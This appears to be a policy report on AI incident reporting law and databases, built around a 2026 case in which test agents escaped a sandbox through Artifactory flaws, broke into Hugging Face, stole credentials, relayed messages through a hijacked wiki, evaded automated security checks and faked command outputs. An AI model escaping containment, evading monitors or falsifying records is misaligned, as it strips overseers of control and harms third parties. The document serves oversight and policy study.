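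JFrog rated this flaw's severity at only 5.3 out of 10. A customer who fixed the most severe flaws first would have fixed several rated 8.8 that were not on CISA's list before fixing this one. According to JFrog's table, the flaw also affected version 7.161.15, which contained the July fixes. Customers who updated promptly in July were therefore still exposed to a flaw that agents had apparently already used. JFrog may have learned of it late, but the delay in fixing it weakens the company's claim to have repaired everything quickly.

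SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) shows that the flaw was public for 15 days before CISA listed it. CISA was faster with the other Artifactory flaw on its list, a critical one that JFrog published on August 28. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026) has marked exploitation as "active" since September 2.

The CVE records for the flaws from the July case mostly read like research findings, but the format is more to blame for this than JFrog. CVE records exist to help customers find and fix flaws, and crediting the finder is a normal courtesy. The credit is misleading here because the finder's employer had also been running the agents that carried out the attack. NCSC addressed this by linking to OpenAI's incident post.

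### Why the entries explain so little about causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that databases lack the information needed to work out why an agent caused harm. They divide the possible causes into

- system factors, such as training and design,
- contextual factors, such as the task, the agent's tools and the information it receives, and
- cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction.

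To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs and written reasoning, access to the system or its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. Databases that depend on voluntary, public information usually have none of this.

The July case involved all three kinds of cause. OpenAI tested its models without the public versions' protections, flaws in Artifactory let the agents out, and the agents misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. The AIID's description mentions only a flaw in a package proxy. A vendor could not have supplied much more, because it sees activity in its own product and logs but not what the agent was trying to do. Databases that rely on vendors will therefore tend to overstate the role of software flaws and bad settings.

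A dispute about the cause can also decide whether an incident gets an entry. Atherton and McGregor consider it out of scope when a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, because the AI did not cause the leak. A company might therefore keep an incident out of the database by persuading everyone that a setting was to blame. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", but that shouldn't exclude its incident, because the model still had to exploit a flaw to get in, and the guide does not require AI to be the only cause.

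### What databases could do about it

Editors can't force a company to disclose anything, but they can record who made each claim and when. An entry would then have a line from July 16, when Hugging Face was still checking, and a later line listing the five customer datasets, instead of "no customer data was stolen". Editors could also record what a company has not addressed. The AI Incident Database already has an example of this on its page about company responses, in an assessment of a Facebook statement that contained nothing about preventing a recurrence. Doing this for 1,460 incidents would take a lot of work, but editors could start with those in which the companies disagree.

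Keeping old versions would help too. The AIID offers a history for each entry, and the OECD could generate a new, dated summary whenever important articles appear. Corrections then have to reach the projects that reuse the data. MIT's incident tracker, for example, runs a language model over AIID reports, so it can pass on their errors as well as the sampling bias MIT acknowledges.

#### Estimating the missing incidents

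Epidemiologists estimate how many cases two lists have both missed by looking at how much the lists overlap, a method called capture-recapture. If one list has a cases, the other has b, and m cases are on both, then

estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose two databases each include half of the 72 disclosed incidents in the earlier example, chosen independently. Each has 36, and 18 are in both, so the estimated total is 36 × 36 / 18 = 72. This matches the number of disclosed incidents but leaves out the other 928, which could not appear in either database. In practice the estimate would probably be below 72. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on largely the same sources, so both will tend to include the same famous cases. If 30 incidents were in both, the estimate would fall to about 43.

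A more useful second list would come from researchers who don't depend on disclosure. Cable, Chiu and colleagues, for example, found traces of agents in the records of a web-scanning service. If researchers like them found a random 100 of the 1,000 incidents, about four would also be among the database's 36. An overlap of four gives an estimate of 900 incidents, while three gives 1,200 and five gives 720. These estimates are imprecise but far closer to 1,000 than the earlier estimate of 72. A real sample wouldn't be random, though, because clumsy agents leave more traces.

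*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) avoided news reports by collecting 183,420 X posts that shared transcripts of AI systems. It found 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing public interest therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, although people may also have become more willing to share screenshots. The method would miss most of the 2026 break-ins, because an agent in a company's private test has no user to post about it.

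*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. It then repeats the calculation with one or two components left out to test whether the result depends on a single source. The check is sensible, but it can't detect a bias that all the sources share, and companies' reluctance to disclose incidents could affect every source that relies on public reports.

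Trout and colleagues also want insurers to build a shared database that includes policyholders' private incidents. Insurers may hear about cases that no newspaper has covered, but Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers virtually never received written findings about a breach. To remedy this, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

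## Who must report under current law, and what those duties miss

A legal duty to report could capture incidents that companies would not volunteer to journalists or database editors. By December 2026, Europe and the United States had imposed several such duties besides the SEC's rule for listed companies, but most of the reports go to authorities that keep them confidential.

### The duties side by side

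California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced AI models. In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers the security of important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and hardware that connect to a network. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, covers attacks on critical infrastructure. A CSIRT is a national team that responds to computer security incidents, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

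| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | No |
| EU code of practice | AI companies that signed it | A serious incident, including a cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office | No |
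| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A malfunction that leads to one of four harms | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authorities | No |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised annual summaries |
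| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | Only annual reports |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud computing | A significant incident affecting their services | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | A CSIRT or national authority | If the authority decides it should |
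| CRA | Makers of products sold in the EU | An actively exploited flaw, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | A CSIRT and ENISA | No, but the maker must tell affected users |
| CIRCIA | Companies in critical infrastructure that CISA's rule covers | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA | Only anonymised summaries |
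| State breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' personal data | Unauthorised access to certain personal data | Varies, for example 30 days in California | The people affected, and often the attorney general | In states that publish the notices |

One of these duties began only recently, and others have not yet begun. The CRA's reporting duty started on September 11, 2026, although the rest of the regulation will not fully apply until December 2027, according to the law firm CMS. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. CIRCIA's duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it.

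The table shows that AI laws require reports from the AI developer, while cybersecurity laws require them from the company that was attacked or that made the flawed product. None of the AI laws requires a developer whose model has broken into a company's systems to tell that company.

That omission weakens the cybersecurity laws too, because their deadlines generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had not contacted them, even a 24-hour deadline might never have started.

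These laws also don't require any authority to compare the developer's report with the vendor's. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems acknowledges that one event can trigger several reporting duties. But according to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance describes how the AI Act limits overlapping obligations and "reporting fatigue". Overlap would be useful to someone checking a vendor's account, because they could compare it with a second report of the same event.

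Officials may still share information informally. The Commission told MLex (2026) that it was working on the summer's incidents with ENISA, which also receives reports under the CRA.

### What OpenAI owed the EU's AI Office

Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report "relevant information about serious incidents", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

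The July break-in does not fit the Act's definition of a serious incident very well. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, to qualify, an AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen test answers and credentials could perhaps count as serious harm to property.

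The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer because it sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. On the weekend of July 18, OpenAI's staff found evidence in system logs of the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. OpenAI went public on July 21, so it told the Commission within five days of finding the evidence.

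The result changes if the clock started with the earlier takeover of Artifactory, which OpenAI's responders discovered on July 5. If that takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by July 10, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report would have created an official record of the first escape before the second caused damage, although the AI Office might not have acted within a day and could not impose fines until August.

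#### The exemption for research

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applied to these tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the July incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and the model unreleased. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch disagree with that conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

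The disagreement depends partly on which model one looks at. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was the main driver of the intrusion. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that the Act's duties apply because that model is on sale in Europe. This is a good argument for the July intrusion, but it would not apply to one that involved only unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

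The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial meant to gather data about a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents inside, so the exemption does not seem to have ended when they reached the internet.

The Commission has suggested a broader reading, telling MLex that using a model internally "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. Uuk's point is a strong reason to want the agents covered, but a court would still have to find that the Act's text covers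 them.

#### Incidents that OpenAI did not clearly report

Much also depends on what the developer itself considers serious. In one case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the incident had no obvious reporting deadline. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the incident public.

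News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI submitted a report on the wiki to the Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on September 7 that it had, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that it had not. Regnier is the better source on what the Commission received, but he would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

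In the RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the code library for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit flaws there. If that account is right, OpenAI may have had nothing to report, but the company that decides whether an incident was serious also holds most of the evidence.

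#### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2. It soon sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). On October 9 its scientific panel of outside experts held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

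*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent formal requests after finding the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said without naming companies that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

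By early December, formal proceedings looked likely. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and had asked whether they affected any organisations in the EU. The sources also said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, despite the research exemption. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

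The Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A reply to the AI Office is therefore more reliable than a blog post, though still one-sided. The power to demand information applies to the model's provider, not to companies such as JFrog or Hugging Face. If Anthropic named its victims in its answer, the Commission could approach them, but the public might still not learn who they were.

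### California's definition and the July facts

SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, use the same definition of a critical safety incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested that definition on what was known about the July break-in.

Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. Only the fourth could cover the break-in. It requires that the model use deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

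Later evidence makes the first condition easier to meet. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans.

Arnold and Llerena accept that OpenAI's test was arguably not designed to provoke deception, so they consider the catastrophic-risk condition the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The July agents did both, on a far smaller scale. OpenAI would also find it awkward to argue that an incident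 it had called "unprecedented" revealed no new risk.

Arnold and Llerena's best criticism is that the law requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceptive before it has investigated. Reviewing the transcripts may take weeks, and a developer that looks less closely is less likely to conclude that it has to report.

Even if California received a report, it would learn little, because the law requires little more than the date and a short description. The report is also exempt from public-records requests. California accepts reports from members of the public too, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but it had no duty to. SB 53 also doesn't require the state to ask an affected company for its account.

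State attorneys general have stronger powers. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can demand evidence that a company would leave out of a short report, and attorneys general can also subpoena vendors. But they normally use this power after an incident is public, so it does little to uncover undisclosed incidents.

### What the affected companies owed

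Hugging Face was the company most likely to have a duty to report under cybersecurity law. It stores customers' models and data online, so it plausibly counts as a cloud computing provider under NIS2, though that also depends on how EU countries have written the directive into their own laws. If Hugging Face became aware of a significant incident on July 13, when it cut the agents off, a warning was due by July 14 and a fuller notification by July 16, the day it published its first account.

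Outsiders can't tell whether Hugging Face sent such a notification, because NIS2 reports are not normally public. The company did report the intrusion to law enforcement, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that it had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI told it on July 20 whose agents were responsible.

State breach laws would apply to Hugging Face only if the agents reached a type of personal data those laws list. In some states, a username together with a password is enough. Hugging Face mentions five customer datasets and various credentials in its accounts of the incident, but doesn't say enough about their contents to show whether these laws apply.

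Modal probably had nothing to report, since the evidence indicates that its platform was not compromised. Its customer might have had a duty to report, but a test application may well have contained no personal data.

JFrog would have owed no report either, because the agents exploited Artifactory on OpenAI's machines and the CRA's reporting duty had not started.

OpenAI is on both sides of the split between AI laws and cybersecurity laws because it was also the victim of a serious intrusion by its own agents. According to The Next Web's summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If NIS2 covers some of OpenAI's services, the company may have owed a second report about the same events.

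| Duty | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Modal | JFrog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Probably, but disputed. It did inform the Commission | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, a hacking test is not a high-risk system | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | Arguable | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | No | No | No |
| NIS2 | Possible, for the intrusion into its own network | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
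| CRA | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect |
| CIRCIA | Only under a final rule | Only under a final rule | Only under a final rule | Unlikely even then |
| State breach laws | Only if agents reached personal data | Only if agents reached personal data | No sign of it | No |

### Is an AI agent a "malicious actor"?

The CRA could fill part of this gap by making a software vendor report an attack on somebody else's machines. The SEC's rule covers only a company's own systems. *CRA Reporting*, by the security company ScanDog, explains that under the CRA a manufacturer must report a flaw that someone has exploited anywhere, even if nobody has attacked the manufacturer itself.

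This duty began just too late to cover JFrog. On August 27, 15 days before it began, CISA added CVE-2026-66384, an Artifactory flaw that seems to be the one from the July case, to its list of exploited flaws. If the same events happened now, JFrog might have to send its first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a vendor would have to report a flaw only if it was actively exploited, meaning there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. The regulation does not address an AI agent that attacks a system by itself during a test.

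"Malicious actor" could mean the company running the agent. OpenAI had not wanted its models to break into anyone's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On this reading, there was no malicious actor in July, and a vendor in JFrog's position would have nothing to report.

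The alternative is to judge the agent by its conduct. It stole credentials and ran code on strangers' servers. Most people would call a human hacker malicious for doing that, even if the hacker only wanted to cheat on an exam. But law normally attributes intent to people and organisations, so a regulator may hesitate to attribute malice to software.

The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, also exclude flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. ScanDog summarises this as an exclusion for "good faith research or internal testing". OpenAI's evaluation was internal, but the recital describes testing that aims to make the system's owner and users safer, and the agents attacked Artifactory to get online. OpenAI's staff later reported the flaws to JFrog in good faith, but that doesn't change how the agents had used them.

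A vendor that preferred not to report would therefore have reason to emphasise the discovery and play down the attack. JFrog's July post did some of this, but not to avoid the CRA's reporting duty, which did not yet apply. Today, the same wording could help a vendor argue that it has nothing to report.

A smaller problem is whether OpenAI's agents had permission. OpenAI owned the machines on which they exploited Artifactory, and it had put the agents there. But it had forbidden them to use the internet, so it is hard to argue that it had permitted them to take over the program that blocked their access.

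#### Other ways to write the rule

Other rules show that the problem comes partly from the wording. CISA's published criteria for its list require reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Because "malicious" describes the code here, CISA could list the flaw without deciding what an agent intended. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) includes mandatory reporting of actively exploited flaws among the regulation's new demands on vendors, so the regulation's definition matters more in Europe than CISA's does for a vendor in the United States.

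The EU's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers use the phrase "suspectedly malicious" for some kinds of incident. This wording suits an investigation better, because a company needs only a reasonable suspicion at the time. Hugging Face had good grounds for suspicion in July, when an unknown intruder was moving through its servers, even though the intruder later turned out to be another company's test.

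Under the CRA, the developer's openness could make a vendor less likely to report. A vendor that knows only that someone is exploiting its product will probably assume malice and report within a day. If the developer calls first to explain that its own agent did it by accident, the vendor has an argument for not reporting.

The CRA's second trigger for reporting is a severe incident affecting a product's security, and its wording does not mention a malicious actor. The recitals connect this trigger to the maker's own development, production or maintenance, so it would not cover an attack on a customer's copy of Artifactory. It might cover what happened at Hugging Face, where agents altered a private code repository, if Hugging Face counts as the maker of the software involved.

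The reading that judges the agent's conduct is better for users, because a working attack is just as dangerous to the next customer whatever the first attacker intended. A cautious vendor would probably report anyway, since the first warning is short and confidential. But the CRA also requires the maker to inform affected users, who may then ask about the attack or leave. A vendor therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the narrower reading until a criminal uses the same flaw and it clearly has to report.

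## Reporting rules that could correct the record

Most current reporting rules require an account of an incident from only one company and keep that account from the public. Regulators in aviation, medicine and road safety have run larger reporting systems for years, and companies have found ways around several of them. Each remedy below borrows from one of those systems.

### Two reports and an office to compare them

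If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the agent's developer would have to tell that company within a day or so. Both companies would then report to the same public office without first agreeing on the wording. The office would ask both companies about any conflicts between their reports, then publish a joint account that marked any points still in dispute.

This would discourage narrowing and reframing, because a vendor would have to describe the incident without knowing what the developer had written. It would also make withholding harder. A vendor can currently stay silent at little risk if the developer doesn't name it publicly, but the office would have its name.

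Nobody does this comparison now. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even within the EU AI Act, reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them.

US medical-device rules require both the hospital and the manufacturer to report a death that a device may have caused. The hospital has ten working days to report it, and the manufacturer has 30 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But hospitals often fail to report. In a round of inspections at 17 hospitals that began in late 2015, the FDA cited 15 for reporting failures. Affected vendors have a similar reason not to report, since doing so brings them work and possibly blame. The office could at least check vendors easily, because every victim on a developer's list should have filed a matching report.

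The companies would still need to talk while they contained the intrusion. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on July 20 by comparing stolen credentials, a server name and a storage account. They could have done that and still written their first accounts separately.

Small vendors would find a duty to report hardest, as many have no lawyer or security team. They should have to report only if an agent got into their systems. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, and thousands of reports about harmless scans would make the useful one hard to find. The developer could send each small vendor a timestamped list of what the agent did on the vendor's systems, and the vendor could confirm or correct it. That would save work but make the vendor's report less independent, so vendors with good logs should file before they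 see the list.

Publishing early can also help attackers. JFrog disclosed a critical Artifactory flaw on August 28, along with fixed versions, and exploitation began days later, according to SecurityWeek. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that by September 2 CISA had listed the flaw as exploited. Customers who were slow to update were exposed despite the fix.

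The office could therefore disclose the break-in, its dates and the parties involved immediately, but hold back technical details until customers have had time to update. OpenAI did something similar in July when it waited a week to name Artifactory. An embargo needs an end date, or it becomes an excuse for withholding the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in software, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw.

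### Fixed fields instead of free narrative

A company describing an incident in its own words can leave out an awkward date without readers noticing. If it must instead fill in a form with fixed fields, and write "unknown" rather than leave a field blank, the omission is obvious. The breach notices that Zou and colleagues studied suggest that companies mostly fill in what the law requires.

Even when reports are mandatory, companies can hide the important fields. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required standard reports on crashes involving automated driving. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, for whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and for the narrative of the crash. Through 2025 Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for its narratives, while Waymo let the public read its own. Outsiders could count Tesla's crashes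 but often couldn't tell from the reports what had happened. An AI incident form should make a company justify each redaction and should never let it hide dates.

Companies can also fill in a field wrongly. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (Lalani et al., 2021) searched the text of device reports for words that suggested a patient had died. It estimated that 17 percent of reports of deaths, or about 31,500, were filed under another category, such as malfunction. The study could find these errors only because the narratives were public, so a good form needs both fields and a narrative.

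Deadlines have a similar weakness. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from manufacturers. Manufacturers filed 71 percent of them within the 30-day limit and took more than six months after learning of the event to file 9 percent. About 15 percent had a missing or invalid date, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

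Tight deadlines may also encourage companies to report a false discovery date, as Lin and She's study of managers' share sales suggests. For the July intrusion, a single box for the date of discovery would have let OpenAI choose among at least five:

- around May 26, when a team saw forbidden internet access
- June 27, when responders traced an alert to agents using a message board to move through the network, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts
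- July 5, when responders found the takeover of Artifactory
- July 19, when another alert started the final investigation
- July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face

Separate boxes on the reporting form for the dates of the first alert, the first human review and the first message to an affected company would remove most of the choice about which date to report. The vendor's deadline could start when it receives the developer's message, since both companies would have a record of that.

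### Preserved logs

Outsiders can check a reporting form only if the evidence still exists. A preservation rule would require the developer to keep its transcripts and the vendor to keep its server logs from the moment either learned of an incident. Investigators could then consult the original records, which would partly counteract the lawyers' practice of putting as little as possible in writing.

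AI agents may also tamper with those records. METR's reviewers found 96 transcripts from the July intrusion, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which an agent had faked the output of a command. All the examples they noticed were small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The reviewers couldn't rule out subtler fakes. They also relied on OpenAI's July 20 copy of the message board, made a day after agents had gained enough access to edit the board. They thought such edits were unlikely but couldn't rule them out.

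An easy safeguard is for each company to send the office a digital fingerprint of its logs on the first day. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The office would learn nothing about the logs' contents, but could later check that the company had handed over the same logs. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal changes an agent had made before then, so the office would still need the vendor's logs for comparison.

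Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and information about the tools an agent used, and give both to investigators on request. An affected vendor is usually neither a developer nor a deployer, so the recommendation doesn't cover its logs.

Reading the logs can cost far more than keeping them. METR estimates that its reviewers spent about $400,000 on AI processing in six days, mostly because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. A small vendor might still struggle with storage. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, so a vendor that deleted logs after 90 days would have had no logs from the break-in left to compare. Logs also contain passwords and customer data, which is a good reason to leave them with the company until an investigator needs them.

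### Protection for companies that report promptly

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Irregular's clients similarly lacked information about one another's incidents in 2026.

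The crash helped bring about the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and pilots who have violated the rules in the past five years.

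A similar waiver for AI incidents would give companies less reason to withhold or delay reports. If a ten-day limit had applied to the June 27 alert, OpenAI would have had to report by July 7 to qualify, the day before its agents got back onto the internet.

Pilots' anonymous reports help airlines learn, but they don't correct the public account of any particular event. They also can't show how common a problem is, because most are voluntary. Removing names would do little to hide an AI developer's identity, since only a few companies build highly capable agents.

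Confidentiality can even make the public record worse. For about two decades the FDA let manufacturers send some device reports to a database that the public couldn't search. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that this hidden database had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one contained reports of nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public database would have badly underestimated the problem. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the hidden data.

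Protecting companies that report incidents can also shield negligent ones. An AI rule could borrow the FAA's exclusions and add one for companies that had ignored an earlier warning. It could also waive regulators' penalties but leave victims free to sue, though lawsuits are much of what companies fear, so this limited protection might persuade few of them to report. Under CIRCIA's compromise for attacks on critical infrastructure, nobody can sue a company for filing a report, and filing doesn't waive legal privilege, but plaintiffs can still seek the underlying facts by other means.

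### Independent investigation

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts, showed how an outside investigator can correct a vendor's account. The last of the three reviews it completed from 2022 to 2024 covered a 2023 attack in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked through a file saved after a software crash. It later found no evidence of this but didn't correct its post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

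The board had no power to demand documents, and some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors. It also had little protection from politics. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would establish a new board. A single department would find it harder to shut down a board that Congress had created.

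The July intrusion had no such board. Its outside reviewers all worked by arrangement with a company that had a part in the incident.

| | METR and Redwood Research | CrowdStrike | Hugging Face's forensic specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Payment | No fee, but free AI processing worth about $400,000 | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| What they examined | Agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration | Agents' actions in both companies' networks, and effects on others | The intrusion and Hugging Face's security policies |
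| What they could see | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, plus interviews with nine researchers | Not public | Not public |
| What the public got | Their own report | OpenAI's statement that CrowdStrike helped validate its findings | Hugging Face's own accounts |

METR and Redwood Research tested whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers noted gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader, partly overlapping set of 1,196. The reviewers traced 100 random messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the message-board activity. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't hide many of the agents involved.

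The bigger weakness was the review's scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the reviewers agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The review excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's handling of the incident. The alert of June 27 fell within the dates, but the questions didn't cover the decision to let the test continue. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on how its staff responded to the warnings, which is where the company had the most to lose.

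OpenAI also allowed the reviewers to quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning, and suggested changes of emphasis and tone. The reviewers acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some judgment calls, but they stood by their conclusions. Money was probably less of a pressure, since METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The reviewers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents had used the same model. The reviewers found that the model made errors and often adopted the attacking agents' point of view.

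Even so, the outside review added a lot. It was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's report was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger thezvi found that OpenAI's report had little self-reflection and that the outside review revealed far more.

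Outsiders can't judge the quality of CrowdStrike's work because they have only OpenAI's description of it. No published review checked JFrog's patch dates or Modal's logs. A company that uses an outside review to support its account should have to publish the reviewer's terms, scope and conclusions.

#### Access by law

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a crash. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers contribute their expertise but excludes their lawyers and insurers, and it writes the report itself. US law also keeps that report out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would weaken one of the main reasons breached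 companies avoid written findings.

METR has also proposed deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would run the models involved, interview staff and search training data, which could take weeks or months. In the July case, reviewers had six days on site and could not run the main model. Investigating every incident as thoroughly as METR proposes would be too expensive, so an office would have to reserve such investigations for the worst incidents.

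### A public log of corrections

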